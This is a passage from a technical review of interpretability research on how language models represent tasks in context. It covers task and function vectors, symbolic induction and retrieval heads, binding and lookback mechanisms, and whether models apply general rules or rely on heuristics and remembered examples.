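4. After layer L, overwrite the residual stream at the arrow with the task vector, and let the remaining layers finish.

They chose L by trying different layers on a separate set of questions, and the middle layers worked best.

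With this procedure, seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights kept about 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy they had when shown the examples, on 18 tasks with one-token answers. Without the examples or the vector, they reached only 10 to 20 per cent.

In another test, Hendel and colleagues left the examples in place and inserted a vector for a different task. Given examples that turned verbs into the past tense, the model was right 96 per cent of the time. When they inserted the vector for the "-ing" form, the model gave that form 95 per cent of the time. When the examples showed the "next letter" task and the vector was for "capital letter", the model performed the vector's task 77 per cent of the time. The later layers therefore seem to rely mainly on the vector even when the examples are available.

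Hendel and colleagues call the second half of the process "rule application" and write it as f(x; θ), where x is the query and θ the task vector. The threshold unit also fits this formula, with c as θ. Their result shows that one vector can carry the information about the task, but not whether the vector represents a rule explicitly. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as successfully formed if the model is about as accurate with the vector as with the examples, and more accurate than with neither, a standard that a switch could also meet.

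### Function vectors

In the same month, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, described a similar vector, which they built from the outputs of particular attention heads. They selected the heads as follows:

1. For each task, run the model on many prompts with correct examples, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
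3. Run the model on the shuffled prompts, replacing one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
4. Average the rise over all tasks, and keep the heads with the largest effects.

In GPT-J, Todd and colleagues selected 10 of the 448 attention heads. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task. They added the vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. This preserves the stream's existing contents, which Hendel and colleagues' procedure replaces.

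The results below are averages over six tasks, such as giving antonyms, capitals and plurals. They cover only questions the model answered correctly when given ten proper examples.

| Model and prompt | Accuracy without the vector | Accuracy with the vector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, shuffled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-J, no examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion weights), shuffled examples | 52.3% | 96.5% |
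| Llama 2 (70 billion weights), no examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |

Todd and colleagues also tried adding the average of the whole residual stream instead of the selected heads' outputs. GPT-J's accuracy was then 79.5 per cent with shuffled examples but only 9.5 per cent with no examples, so the choice of heads matters. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After a phrase such as "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave an antonym 0.3 per cent of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7 per cent of the time with it.

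A function vector might work simply by making likely answers more probable. The vector for capitals, converted directly into a ranking of tokens, favours "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". To test this explanation, Todd and colleagues built new vectors that reproduced only a function vector's 100 top-ranked tokens. When these replaced the originals, accuracy without examples fell from 48.2 to 4.8 per cent for antonyms and from 83.2 to 58.1 per cent for capitals, so promoting likely answers may explain part of the effect for capitals.

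Function vectors lose most of their effect when researchers add them in late layers. Todd and colleagues conclude that a function vector "triggers" a procedure in the layers that follow rather than performing the task itself. The trigger could be an instruction that those layers read or a signal they respond to.

### Decodable, causal and invariant

If the model kept an instruction active while it worked through a prompt, the vector should be available at every token after the first examples. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, looked for it in Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights. Their prompts alternated questions marked "Q:" with answers marked "A:". Once the prompt had shown a full example, a linear probe could identify which of 14 tasks was under way from almost any of these formatting tokens. They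 also inserted the activations from these tokens at the matching token of a prompt without examples. Only activations from the colon just before the answer reliably restored the model's ability to do the task, while those from most of the other formatting tokens restored almost none of it.

The model has decodable information about the task throughout the prompt, but a pattern that can make it perform the task appears mainly when it is about to answer. This separation is incomplete, because activations from the colon after "Q" partly restored the task when Li and colleagues inserted them at the colon before the answer. Some of the same information is evidently present earlier, in a place where the model does not normally use it to answer.

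Other prompts required several tasks in a row, such as an antonym followed by a translation. Inserting the vector from the colon made the model do only the first task. Vectors for the later tasks formed at the commas between the answers, but inserting those alone did not fully restore the tasks. No single vector in these prompts held the whole sequence in a form the model could carry out, whereas a computer's memory can hold a full sequence of instructions.

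*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) uses "decodable" differently, to mean that the correct *answer* can be read from the activations. Nadaf tested 12 tasks in six models. For each task, Nadaf subtracted the average activations on prompts without examples from those on prompts with examples, then added the difference to the activations on new prompts. In ten of the 72 combinations of task and model, this vector made the model do the task, even though applying the model's output layer directly to each layer's activations never ranked the answer among the top ten tokens. A probe with a hidden layer recovered the answer in five of those ten cases, even after Hewitt and Liang's check with random labels.

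Differences in method may partly explain this gap. The decoders examined runs without the vector, in which the model may not have been doing the task. They also had to find the first token of the answer immediately, whereas a generated answer counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in a few tokens. When Nadaf examined runs with the vector, the answer stayed almost unreadable for some tasks in Llama models, but in one Mistral model its readability for the colours of objects rose from about 1 to 92 per cent. Decoding the answer is therefore not a general test of whether a vector is having an effect.

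The third property, invariance, most clearly separates a rule such as "give the opposite" from a habit tied to one kind of prompt. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for seven relations, such as antonym and plural, from English prompts, prompts in another language and multiple-choice questions. They compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights, vectors from the same type of question had an average similarity of 0.90, even for different relations. Vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts.

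Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts shared a relation, even if the prompts had different formats. They called the sum of these heads' outputs a "concept vector". In each of four models, at most four of the 20 heads that scored highest on this similarity measure were also among the 20 with the largest causal effects.

Researchers compared the vectors' effects on prompts that mixed examples of antonyms with examples of translation into French and ended with a word such as "salty". Without an added vector, the model favoured the French translation. The antonym function vector from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The one from French prompts instead promoted the beginnings of French words, and the one from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. The concept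 vector raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whichever of the three kinds of prompt it came from. But concept vectors only strengthened tasks that the prompt already demonstrated, and had almost no effect on prompts without examples.

Nadaf's results seem to contradict this, because vectors from one wording usually worked with another. In the base version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, antonym vectors reached 74 per cent accuracy both with the wording they came from and with seven others. But all of Nadaf's wordings named or described the task, as in "The opposite of X is", so the prompt receiving the vector supplied part of the information, and none changed the form of the answer as much as a multiple-choice question does. Nadaf also found that the angle between two vectors is a very poor predictor of whether one will work in place of the other, so the brackets and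 French words are better evidence against invariance than the right angles.

Claims about a stored rule are hard to judge because the most general activation pattern is not the one that starts the task. The function vector for antonyms behaves more like "give the opposite in this format". It could still be an instruction, but a narrower one than its name suggests.

### What the vectors are made of

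If a function vector is an instruction, its parts should correspond to parts of the rule, but the parts researchers have found so far do not. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found parts that correspond to individual examples in the prompt. Working mainly with a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion weights, they extracted a vector for each example by preventing the last token from attending to the other examples. A weighted sum of these vectors closely matched the full function vector, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, and inserting the sum into the model produced most of the full vector's effect.

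The weights in this sum depend partly on how informative the examples are. An example that fits both "copy the word" and "change its letters" does little to identify the task, and the heads gave more attention to examples that fitted only one of the two. This is a sensible way to gather evidence about which task is under way. But each term in the sum is a vector for the whole task, so the sum does not divide the rule into a condition and an action, or into successive steps.

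The selected heads do not all support the correct answer either. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) tested three small Pythia models on prompts in which a hidden rule, such as "A if the numbers add up to more than 7", assigned the label A or B to pairs of numbers. Among the heads that responded to the labels in the examples, some ("writers") supported the correct answer and others ("cancellers") suppressed it. Setting the cancellers' outputs to zero raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule family.

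In one case, removing only the writers and removing only the cancellers had large, opposite effects on the model's preference for the correct label, while removing both had almost no effect. Ablating the whole group would therefore have suggested that these heads did nothing. The heads' roles also changed with the task. One group acted as cancellers for a hidden rule but supported correct answers for antonyms. However, these models were not good at the rules. The largest gain was from 54.6 to 61.4 per cent, where guessing gives about 50 per cent. The study is therefore better evidence of how heads combine than of how a model carries a rule it has mastered.

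The method of choosing heads may matter less than it first appeared. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) predicted each head's output from its average attention pattern and selected the heads whose outputs differed most from the prediction. Vectors built from these differences worked about as well as vectors from heads chosen by causal effect, so transferable vectors are not just a by-product of selecting heads for their effect on the answer.

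### Evidence that vectors work as instructions

If function vectors specify tasks instead of selecting them, their parts should work in new combinations. Todd and colleagues tested this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They had vectors for copying the first item, copying the last item and giving the capital of the first item. From these they calculated a vector for giving the capital of the last:

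`v(last, capital) = v(first, capital) + v(last, copy) − v(first, copy)`

If the vectors have one part for the position and another for the operation, the subtraction removes "first" and "copy", leaving "last" and "capital". The model should then answer "Paris".

| Task on the last item | Ten examples in the prompt | Function vector extracted for the task | Vector calculated from three others |
|---|---|---|---|
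| Give the capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Capitalise | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Put into the past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Translate into French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

The result for capitals is the study's best evidence that function vectors have reusable parts. The calculated vector did better than one extracted for the task, and better than the examples themselves. But the method largely failed for French and for the past tense. Todd and colleagues suggest that it works when choosing a word and transforming it depend on separate mechanisms. In that case the vector may act like two switches, one that selects the word's position and one that selects the operation. They can produce combinations that never appeared in training, but only from settings that each switch already has.

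Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, tested whether part of a model's activations represents the same operation for both numbers and letters. The model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion weights, had to give the next or previous item in a sequence of 16 numbers or 16 letters. Shan subtracted the activations for "next after 3" from those for "previous to 3" and added the difference to a prompt asking for the letter after "i". If the difference carries the change from "next" to "previous", the answer should move from "j" towards "h". The answer did move towards "h", and it moved more than when Shan added differences from the wrong operation or random vectors of equal length.

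This was the only one of 36 planned combinations of wording, subjects and operations to pass in two separate rounds. In most of the other 35, the model was too inaccurate at the task itself for Shan to test the vector, so they were not all failures of transfer. The result is a small piece of evidence that an operation can be carried from one subject to another. It does not identify a single vector that means "previous", because Shan computed a new difference for every number.

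### Evidence that vectors select existing abilities

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue that an inserted task vector works like a single example that combines all the examples in the prompt. In a simplified transformer without softmax, one example gives the model the matrix vkᵀ, where k represents the example's input and v its output. This matrix has rank one, like a ROME update, so all its outputs are multiples of v.

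That is too little for a task such as "switch the case", where a becomes A and B becomes b. Ignoring which letter it is, we can write lower case as (1, 0) and upper case as (0, 1). Switching the case then needs the table [0 1; 1 0], which earlier took two stored associations to build. If we blend one example in each direction, the inputs add up to (1, 1) and so do the outputs, which gives the table [1 1; 1 1]. For a lower-case letter, this table returns (1, 1), which supports both cases equally.

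More generally, suppose a rank-one table turns x into y and y into x. Both are then multiples of the same vector, so y = cx for some number c, and x = cy. Then c² = 1, so y can only be x or −x. Dong and colleagues therefore predicted that a single task vector would fail on most two-way mappings, except copying and perhaps antonyms, if the vectors for opposite words are roughly each other's negatives. They tested this on a Llama model with 7 billion weights.

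| Task | Accuracy with ten examples | Accuracy with a task vector |
|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 100% | 91% |
| Upper to lower case | 100% | 99% |
| Switch the case | 100% | 55% |
| English to French | 83% | 84% |
| French to English | 82% | 70% |
| Translate in either direction | 54% | 35% |
| Copy a letter | 100% | 98% |
| Antonym | 83% | 73% |

In the case-switching task, the vector usually produced the right letter, but it could be upper or lower case, as in the two-number example. The proof concerns simplified transformers, so it does not establish why the Llama model fails. Another possible explanation is that pretraining gives a model much more practice with antonyms than with switching case, so one vector can select the first ability but not the second. Under either explanation, Dong and colleagues' result is evidence against the vector being a general-purpose instruction,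 because "If the letter is lower case, make it upper case; otherwise make it lower case" is a very short program that the model can follow when the examples are in the prompt.

Other tasks that need more than a direct mapping from word to word show a similar pattern. Li and colleagues found that, on two tasks that required counting the colours or fruits in a list of three, vectors recovered less than half of the accuracy that 32 examples gave. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tested vectors on sentences such as "I do not call customer service often". Accuracy reached 80 to 90 per cent for finding the negating word, but was between 0 and 50 per cent for finding the part of the sentence that it negates, even though the test used only sentences that the models got right with ten examples. The second task may be harder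 partly because its answer is often several words long.

Nadaf's vectors worked best on tasks the models could already partly do without examples, which is further evidence for selection. Across tasks, the correlation between how well the vectors worked and how well the model did without examples was 0.72 to 0.87, depending on the model. Nadaf also found that the vectors convert into incoherent lists of tokens, and takes this as evidence that they encode "computational instructions" and not answers. This finding fits selection too, because a vector that only selects an existing ability wouldn't contain the answers either.

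These results fit the view that an activation pattern selects an existing ability better than the view that it carries a rule. A typical function vector triggers an ability already in the weights, in a particular format, and the cases where adding vectors works suggest that one vector can make more than one selection at once. However, most of the experiments used familiar tasks with one-word answers, for which selecting an existing ability is enough, so they could not have revealed a richer code even if the models had one.

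A better test would use an unfamiliar rule with several parts, such as the earlier one for reversing or extending words. Researchers could extract vectors for several versions of the rule, use them to calculate the vector for a version the model has never seen, and check whether only the intended part of the behaviour changes. Success would show that the vector has the structure of a rule. Researchers would still have to trace what the later layers do with each part to find out whether the model uses that structure.

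## Testing whether attention looks up and applies a rule

Attention heads produce function vectors, and other heads in later layers may read them. Attention is also the part of a transformer that most resembles a memory, because a head fetches values from other positions much as a control unit fetches the contents of an address. If a network reads rules from its prompt, it probably does so through attention. But the values a head fetches may not be rules, so we need to know what heads fetch and how precisely they do it.

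### Fetching one item or a blend

Suppose three positions hold the values 10, 40 and 70. A computer reading the first position would return exactly 10, but an attention head returns an average of all three values, weighted by the softmax of its match scores, and this average may not equal any of them. If the scores are 5, 1 and 1, the first position gets about 96 per cent of the weight, and the head returns 11.6. If the scores are 2, 1 and 1, the first position gets only about 58 per cent, and the head returns 29.

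A "hard" lookup returns a single item, and a "soft" lookup returns a weighted mixture. Attention is always soft to some degree, but it can come very close to a hard lookup. How close depends partly on the length of the text. An item that scores 4 points above each of the others gets 96 per cent of the weight when there are two others, but only 5 per cent when there are 1,000. To get 96 per cent with 1,000 others, it has to score about 10 points above each of them.

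A blend can still produce the right answer. If the three values are vectors that favour the tokens "cat", "dog" and "fox", a 58 per cent weight on the "cat" vector can be enough to rank "cat" first. Blending is more of a problem when the next head uses the retrieved item as an address for another lookup, because it may fetch a mixture of the wrong things.

### What an induction head looks up

The induction head performs the best-known lookup in a transformer. In the string "K Q T Z K", a head in an early layer marks Q as "preceded by K". At the last K, the induction head forms a query that matches this mark. If Q's position scores 5 and the other four score 1, Q gets 93 per cent of the attention, and the head copies Q as the next token.

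If we replace the Q with an X, the head copies X. It conforms to the rule "predict whatever followed this token last time", and it can do so for tokens that never occurred together in training. But only the tokens come from the string. To make the head copy the token *before* the earlier K, a researcher would have to change its weights or those of the early head. The induction head is therefore a good candidate for a tacit rule that operates on data it looks up.

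### A rule about arbitrary tokens

Some patterns can't be continued by copying what came next before. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models prompts like this:

`iac ^ ilege ^ iac`

`ptest ^ yi ^ ptest`

`ks ^ ixe ^`

The examples follow the rule ABA, in which the third item repeats the first, so the answer is "ks". Other prompts followed ABB, in which the third item repeats the second. The researchers drew the tokens at random, so learned associations between words don't help. An ordinary induction head doesn't help either, because "ks" has never followed anything that the prompt repeats. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights got 95 per cent right after two examples.

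Yang and colleagues propose that three kinds of attention head do this in sequence:

1. *Symbol abstraction heads*, in early layers, work at the third item of each completed example. They find the earlier item with the same token but copy its place in the example and not the token itself. The third item thereby acquires the label "A" or "B".
2. *Symbolic induction heads*, in middle layers, work at the end of the prompt. They attend to the third items of the completed examples and predict that the next item will have the same label.
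3. *Retrieval heads*, in later layers, use this label to find the matching item in the unfinished example, and copy its token.

To test this, they separated the label, which they call a variable, from the token with two kinds of patching, each with its own donor prompt.

| Prompt | Completed examples | Unfinished example | Answer | Variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that receives the patch | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks | A |
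| Donor with a different variable | ilege iac iac, yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks | B |
| Donor with a different token | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest | ixe ks | ixe | A |

The first donor has the same answer as the receiving prompt, so copying a component that carries only the answer token should change nothing. But copying the variable B should make the retrieval heads attend to the second item of the unfinished example, and the model should answer "ixe", which is wrong for both prompts. The second donor follows the same rule as the receiving prompt, so copying the variable should change nothing, but copying the answer token should again change the answer to "ixe".

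The effects appeared where the proposal predicts. Patches from the first donor worked in early layers at the third items and in middle layers at the end of the prompt. Patches from the second donor worked in later layers at the end of the prompt. Ablating the highest-scoring heads of any one kind quickly brought the probability of the correct answer to zero. When the researchers ablated the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all of the model's 5,120 heads to get the same result.

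The outputs of the first two kinds of head also retain some information about the tokens, so the variables are not perfectly abstract. But a classifier that learned to tell ABA from ABB with one set of tokens was over 98 per cent accurate with entirely different tokens, so part of the output does not depend on the tokens.

Yang and colleagues found the same three stages in eight other models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Four GPT-2 models did poorly at the task and showed no robust sign of symbol abstraction heads. The stages also appeared in letter-string and word analogies, although the individual heads varied more from one relation to another in word analogies.

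The symbolic induction heads were nearly the same heads that produce function vectors (the two scores had a correlation of 0.86) and had little in common with ordinary induction heads (0.11). This helps clarify what a function vector can contain, since in this task it indicates which item to copy.

Yang and colleagues compare the last stage to "dereferencing", or following a pointer. A pointer is a stored number that gives the location of something else in a computer's memory. If cell 9 holds the number 4, following the pointer means fetching the contents of cell 4. Similarly, the model has the variable A at the end of the prompt and uses it to fetch "ks" from another position. It can only do this if something marks "ks" as an A, and Yang and colleagues assume models can make such marks.

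### The same heads with one example or none

The large Llama model is nearly perfect after two examples, so testing it reveals little about what the examples contribute. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) therefore studies three smaller models, mainly Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights. Gemma gets 17 per cent of ABA prompts right after one example and 99 per cent after ten.

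The attention heads that matter most with ten examples already matter with one. In each of the three stages, three or four of Gemma's top five heads stayed in the top five at one, two, four and ten examples. Their effects grew up to eightfold with more examples. The ranking was less stable in a Qwen model, mostly because the leading heads swapped places.

Wessel then copied these heads' outputs from runs with ten examples into runs with one or none. With no examples, the prompt is just "ks ^ ixe ^".

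| Outputs copied into Gemma, ABA rule | Accuracy with one example | Accuracy with no examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 1% |
| Retrieval heads | 67% | 18% |
| Symbolic induction heads | 71% | 31% |
| Symbolic induction heads, from a prompt with other tokens | 54% | 23% |
| All available stages | 88% | 56% |
| Randomly chosen other heads | 9% | 0.5% |

A prompt without examples doesn't specify a rule, so the 1 per cent in the last column doesn't show a failure to follow one. The copied activations supply the rule. The model tends to repeat the first token when they come from an ABA run and the second when they come from an ABB run.

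The result for the retrieval heads is hard to interpret because the donor prompt ended with the same two tokens as the receiving prompt, so these heads' outputs may have contained the answer. Wessel argues that an injected answer would have raised accuracy to 99 per cent, as with ten examples. But an answer injected through only a few of the model's heads could also fall short of that. The prompts with other tokens are better evidence, because a donor that doesn't contain "ks" can't pass it on. In Gemma, they produced about 70 per cent of the improvement that matching tokens did, and in a Llama model with 8 billion weights, they worked about as well as matching tokens.

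Wessel also built a function vector for each rule, following Todd and colleagues' method, and added it to prompts without examples. This raised accuracy on ABA from 1 to 86 per cent. When Wessel set the retrieval heads' outputs to zero as well, accuracy was only 13 per cent. Removing the symbolic induction heads instead lowered accuracy only to 65 per cent on ABA and made no difference on ABB. The vector can therefore replace most of what the symbolic induction heads contribute, but the model still needs the retrieval heads to turn it into an answer.

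The vector worked this well only after Wessel multiplied it by 25. At its original size, it raised accuracy to just 2 per cent. Adding such a large vector may put the network into a state it never enters by itself. Random vectors of the same length brought accuracy to zero, so the vector's direction matters, not just its size. Still, the experiment is better evidence of what the retrieval heads can read than of what they normally receive.

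Wessel concludes that examples amplify a signal in a circuit already in the weights rather than specify a new computation. The evidence is that the same heads matter most however many examples there are, their outputs still work in prompts with fewer examples, and the last stage works without examples once it receives a suitable signal.

Part of this conclusion holds for every transformer, because a prompt can't add heads or change their weights. The finding that additional examples strengthen the same heads instead of involving others is more informative, but it doesn't settle whether the heads read a rule. The table of Turing's universal machine is also complete before anyone writes on the tape. The universal machine differs from other machines in the range of things its input can make it do. Wessel's main experiments show two such behaviors, copying the first item and copying the second.

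### Marks that bind one word to another

The marks that retrieval needs have been easier to study in ordinary sentences. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) used texts in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, without naming either city. To output the name of Bob's city, a model has to track which country goes with which person.

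Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model adds a matching pair of vectors, which they call binding IDs, to the activations for Alice and France, and a different matching pair to those for Bob and Thailand. The model then finds Bob's country by matching its binding ID to Bob's. If they are right, swapping the two countries' binding IDs should make the model answer that Alice lives in Bangkok and Bob lives in Paris.

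They estimated the difference between the first and second marks by averaging over many texts, then exchanged the two countries' marks by adding this difference to one country's activations and subtracting it from the other's. In a LLaMA model with 30 billion weights, accuracy fell from at least 99 per cent to at most 3 per cent. When they exchanged the people's marks as well, the pairs matched again and accuracy returned to at least 97 per cent. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

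The marks are not specific to countries. Marks taken from a task about coloured shapes gave 71 per cent accuracy with three people and three countries, where guessing gives 33 per cent. But the marks are less distinct than a computer's addresses. When Feng and Steinhardt gave two pairs nearly identical marks, the model did little better than guess between them, whereas a computer can tell cell 6 from cell 7 even though the numbers are close. Models also don't always use this method. Feng and Steinhardt found a question format in which the model binds the words more directly.

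*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest evidence that a model fetches something by reference. In one of its stories, Bob fills a container with beer, and then Carla fills another with coffee. Llama 3 with 70 billion weights has to output the drink Carla believes is in hers. A second story reverses the order of the characters and changes the drinks, so the correct answer is the first drink, tea.

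The researchers copied the last token's activations from the second story into the first. After layer 56, this changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", as expected if the activations contained the drink itself. Between layers 34 and 52, it changed the answer to "beer". Beer is the first drink in the story that received the patch, and it answers neither question, so the activations in these layers must contain something like "the first drink" and not the name of a drink.

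Prakash and colleagues call this mechanism a lookback. The model puts one copy of a reference next to the information and another where it will use the information, and attention later connects the two copies. The researchers describe two lookbacks in a row. The first uses the character and the container to determine which drink to fetch, and the second fetches it.

### Variables or positions

The "variables" in these experiments may be only position codes. "The first drink" and "the first item" both describe a place in a sequence. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) likewise found a part of the activations that mainly encodes the order in which entities and attributes appear and affects which attribute the model binds to which entity.

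Feng and Steinhardt altered the position information that the model attaches to each token, so that the two people appeared to have swapped places, and the answers barely changed. The marks therefore don't encode a location in the text, but they could still record which pair the model processed first.

The position reading is well supported in the ABA task. Nothing in the unfinished example "ks ^ ixe ^" repeats, so "ks" is an A only because it comes first. Yang and colleagues themselves suppose that the symbol abstraction heads copy an item's position within its example. They also used four-item rules such as AABA and ABCB to test what the queries and keys of the symbolic induction heads represent. Position within the example fitted better (correlations of 0.63 and 0.73) than the variable of the previous item (0.33 and 0.29).

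A rule that uses a position code, such as "copy item 1", works for any tokens, and on these prompts it is the same rule as ABA. A variable in a programming language is more general because a program can find the value of x wherever it was assigned. Examples such as "x = ks, y = ixe: ks" and "y = yi, x = ptest: ptest" could test which one a model uses. The model would need a different position code for each example, but could use the variable "x" for both.

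Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, made a similar separation for bound words. One prompt lists, in order, what four people love (Ann ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea) and ends with the question of what Tim loves. The donor prompt pairs the same words differently (Joe ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea) and ends with the question of what Ann loves. The researchers took the donor's activations at the last token, just before the model retrieves its answer, and copied them into the model's run on the first prompt. The model's answer then depends on what those activations contain.

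| What the copied activations contain | Answer to the first prompt |
|---|---|
| The position of the pair (second) | jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A direct pointer to the donor's answer (pie) | pie |

With 20 groups of words in the prompt, position almost entirely determined the answer for the first and last groups, but only about 20 per cent of the time for those in the middle. There, the name and the direct pointer often determined the answer. A simulation that used only position scored 0.44 for similarity to the model's output probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. Treating all 20 answers as equally likely scored higher, at 0.50, and a simulation that used position, name and pointer scored 0.95. The same mixture appeared in nine models with 2 billion to 72 billion weights.

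The three signals also differ in how sharply they pick out an item. In the middle of the list, the position signal spread over neighbouring groups, so errors tended to fall near the correct one. The name and the direct pointer each favoured a single group. One retrieval can therefore combine a soft lookup with two fairly hard ones.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether the direct pointer is just the answer itself by using donors whose answer, such as "cod", didn't appear in the receiving prompt. The model did not output "cod" when they copied the activations at the usual layer, but it did when they copied them one layer later. The activations at the usual layer must therefore have contained a reference to the answer, which had nothing to refer to in the receiving prompt.

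Models evidently use other kinds of reference besides position codes. Lookup by name is the closest to a program's variable, since "Ann" leads to "ale" wherever the sentence is. But the position signal is reliable in short lists, and the unfinished example in the ABA task has only two items to choose from, so the model need not be using anything more abstract there than "first" and "second".

### What attention fetches, and what acts on it

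In each of these experiments, attention fetches a token, a label or a reference to another position. How the model then uses it depends on the weights. For example, the retrieval heads copy the token they find, even though the prompt contains no instruction to copy it.

An order in the machine that Burks and colleagues designed combined a memory location with an operation. The ABA and ABB examples supply only something like the location, item 1 or item 2, because the operation is always "copy" and is built into the heads. The examples still do more than select among ready-made answers, since the same location can hold any token.

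The letter analogies are a partial exception. If the examples advance the last letter, "w x y" should become "w x z", and z appears nowhere in the prompt, so copying alone can't produce it. In Wessel's tests on Gemma, the heads with the largest effects in the second and third stages were the same as in the ABA task. Some signal must make the model give the next letter rather than the previous one. However, counting up the alphabet is a familiar skill, so the signal could select that skill without describing it. The tests also identify which heads matter but don't show what turns y into z.

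The experiment with beer and coffee could be adapted to operations. Suppose a prompt contains "blue means reverse the word, red means repeat its last letter" and then "blue: lamp", which should give "pmal". A donor prompt contains "red means drop the first letter, blue means double the first letter" and then "red: lamp", which should give "amp". If a researcher copies the donor's reference to "red" into the model's run on the first prompt before the model has fetched the definition, the answer should become "lampp", which is right for neither prompt. If the model instead refers to definitions by position, the answer should stay "pmal", because both prompts use the first definition. An answer of "lampp" would show that attention had fetched an operation by name, but not whether later layers use the definition's parts or only match it to a familiar task.

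Prakash and colleagues' prompts included a written rule to answer "unknown" when a character is unaware of something. Their interventions traced the characters, the containers, the drinks and the sentences about who can see whom. The results show in detail how the model finds the facts that the rule applies to, but not how the instruction takes effect.

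## Telling a general rule from heuristics and remembered examples

The weights can turn what attention fetches into a correct answer in very different ways. A model that adds two-digit numbers might carry out one procedure that works for any pair. It might combine heuristics, such as "two odd numbers have an even total". Or it might have memorised many sums and fill in the rest from similar ones. An intervention that changes the answer does not show which of these the model is doing, because a researcher can intervene on a heuristic or a memory as easily as on a general procedure.

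### Strict and partial matching

Psychologists faced the same problem in studying people. *Similarity and rules* (Hahn and Chater, 1998) proposed a criterion based on how a system compares a new case with what it has stored. Suppose the new case is a large, brown, furry animal that barks and has teeth. A system with the rule "if it barks and is furry, it is a dog" checks only those two features, and the condition is either met or not met. A system that works by similarity compares the animal with remembered animals in all their detail. Each remembered animal matches to some degree, and the system gives the new animal the label of the closest match.

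| | The stored item is more general than the new case | The stored item is as specific as the new case |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing match | Rule | Memory of exact cases, like a lookup table |
| Match by degree | Comparison with a list of typical features | Similarity to remembered examples |

The same item can serve as a rule or as a basis for similarity, depending on how a system uses it. "Monkeys like bananas" serves as a rule when someone applies it to a new monkey, and as a basis for similarity when someone guesses from it that gorillas like bananas too.

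A system's answers alone are often not enough to tell whether it applies a general rule or relies on heuristics and remembered examples. In one psychology experiment, an invented creature counted as a "builder" if it had at least two of three features: long legs, an angular body and spots. A system could apply that rule, or it could compare each creature with a typical builder and accept anything close enough. A single threshold unit, `step(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1.5)`, gives the same answers. According to Hahn and Chater, the unit uses neither a rule nor similarity, because it does not match its input to a stored representation of anything. They say the same of ordinary networks trained by backpropagation. Similar inputs tend to give similar outputs in such a network, but this doesn't mean the network compares them, just as similar rocks make similar splashes without the water comparing the rocks.

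That conclusion is less certain for transformers. One of Hahn and Chater's reasons was that multiplying an input vector by a row of weights is a reliable measure of similarity only if all input vectors have the same length. Otherwise, a longer vector can score higher than an exact match. Most transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer, which largely removes this problem. Attention also compares queries with keys from earlier tokens, so a transformer could in principle compare a new case with examples in its prompt.

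Hahn and Chater use "rule" to mean something close to an explicit rule, since they require a stored representation that affects behaviour. Their two questions are still useful for tacit rules. We can ask how general a condition a component responds to, and whether it responds sharply or by degrees.

They also assessed which experiments can tell rules from similarity, and found few that were decisive. Tests of extrapolation are among the best. If people learn to press a button for longer when a shape is larger, they give a very long press for a shape bigger than any they have seen. A system that copied its response from the nearest remembered shape would not do this, so extrapolation is evidence against that kind of copying. It doesn't establish a rule, because a single unit that multiplies its input by a constant would also extrapolate.

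Hahn and Chater also suggested looking at errors. Someone who learned "not red, or a triangle" and misremembered it as "not red, and a triangle" would make mistakes on all kinds of shapes, whereas someone who misremembered one example would make mistakes only on shapes like it. They knew of nobody who had tried this with people. Researchers can deliberately cause such failures in a network by ablating parts of it.

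### From the past tense to "-ity" and "-ness"

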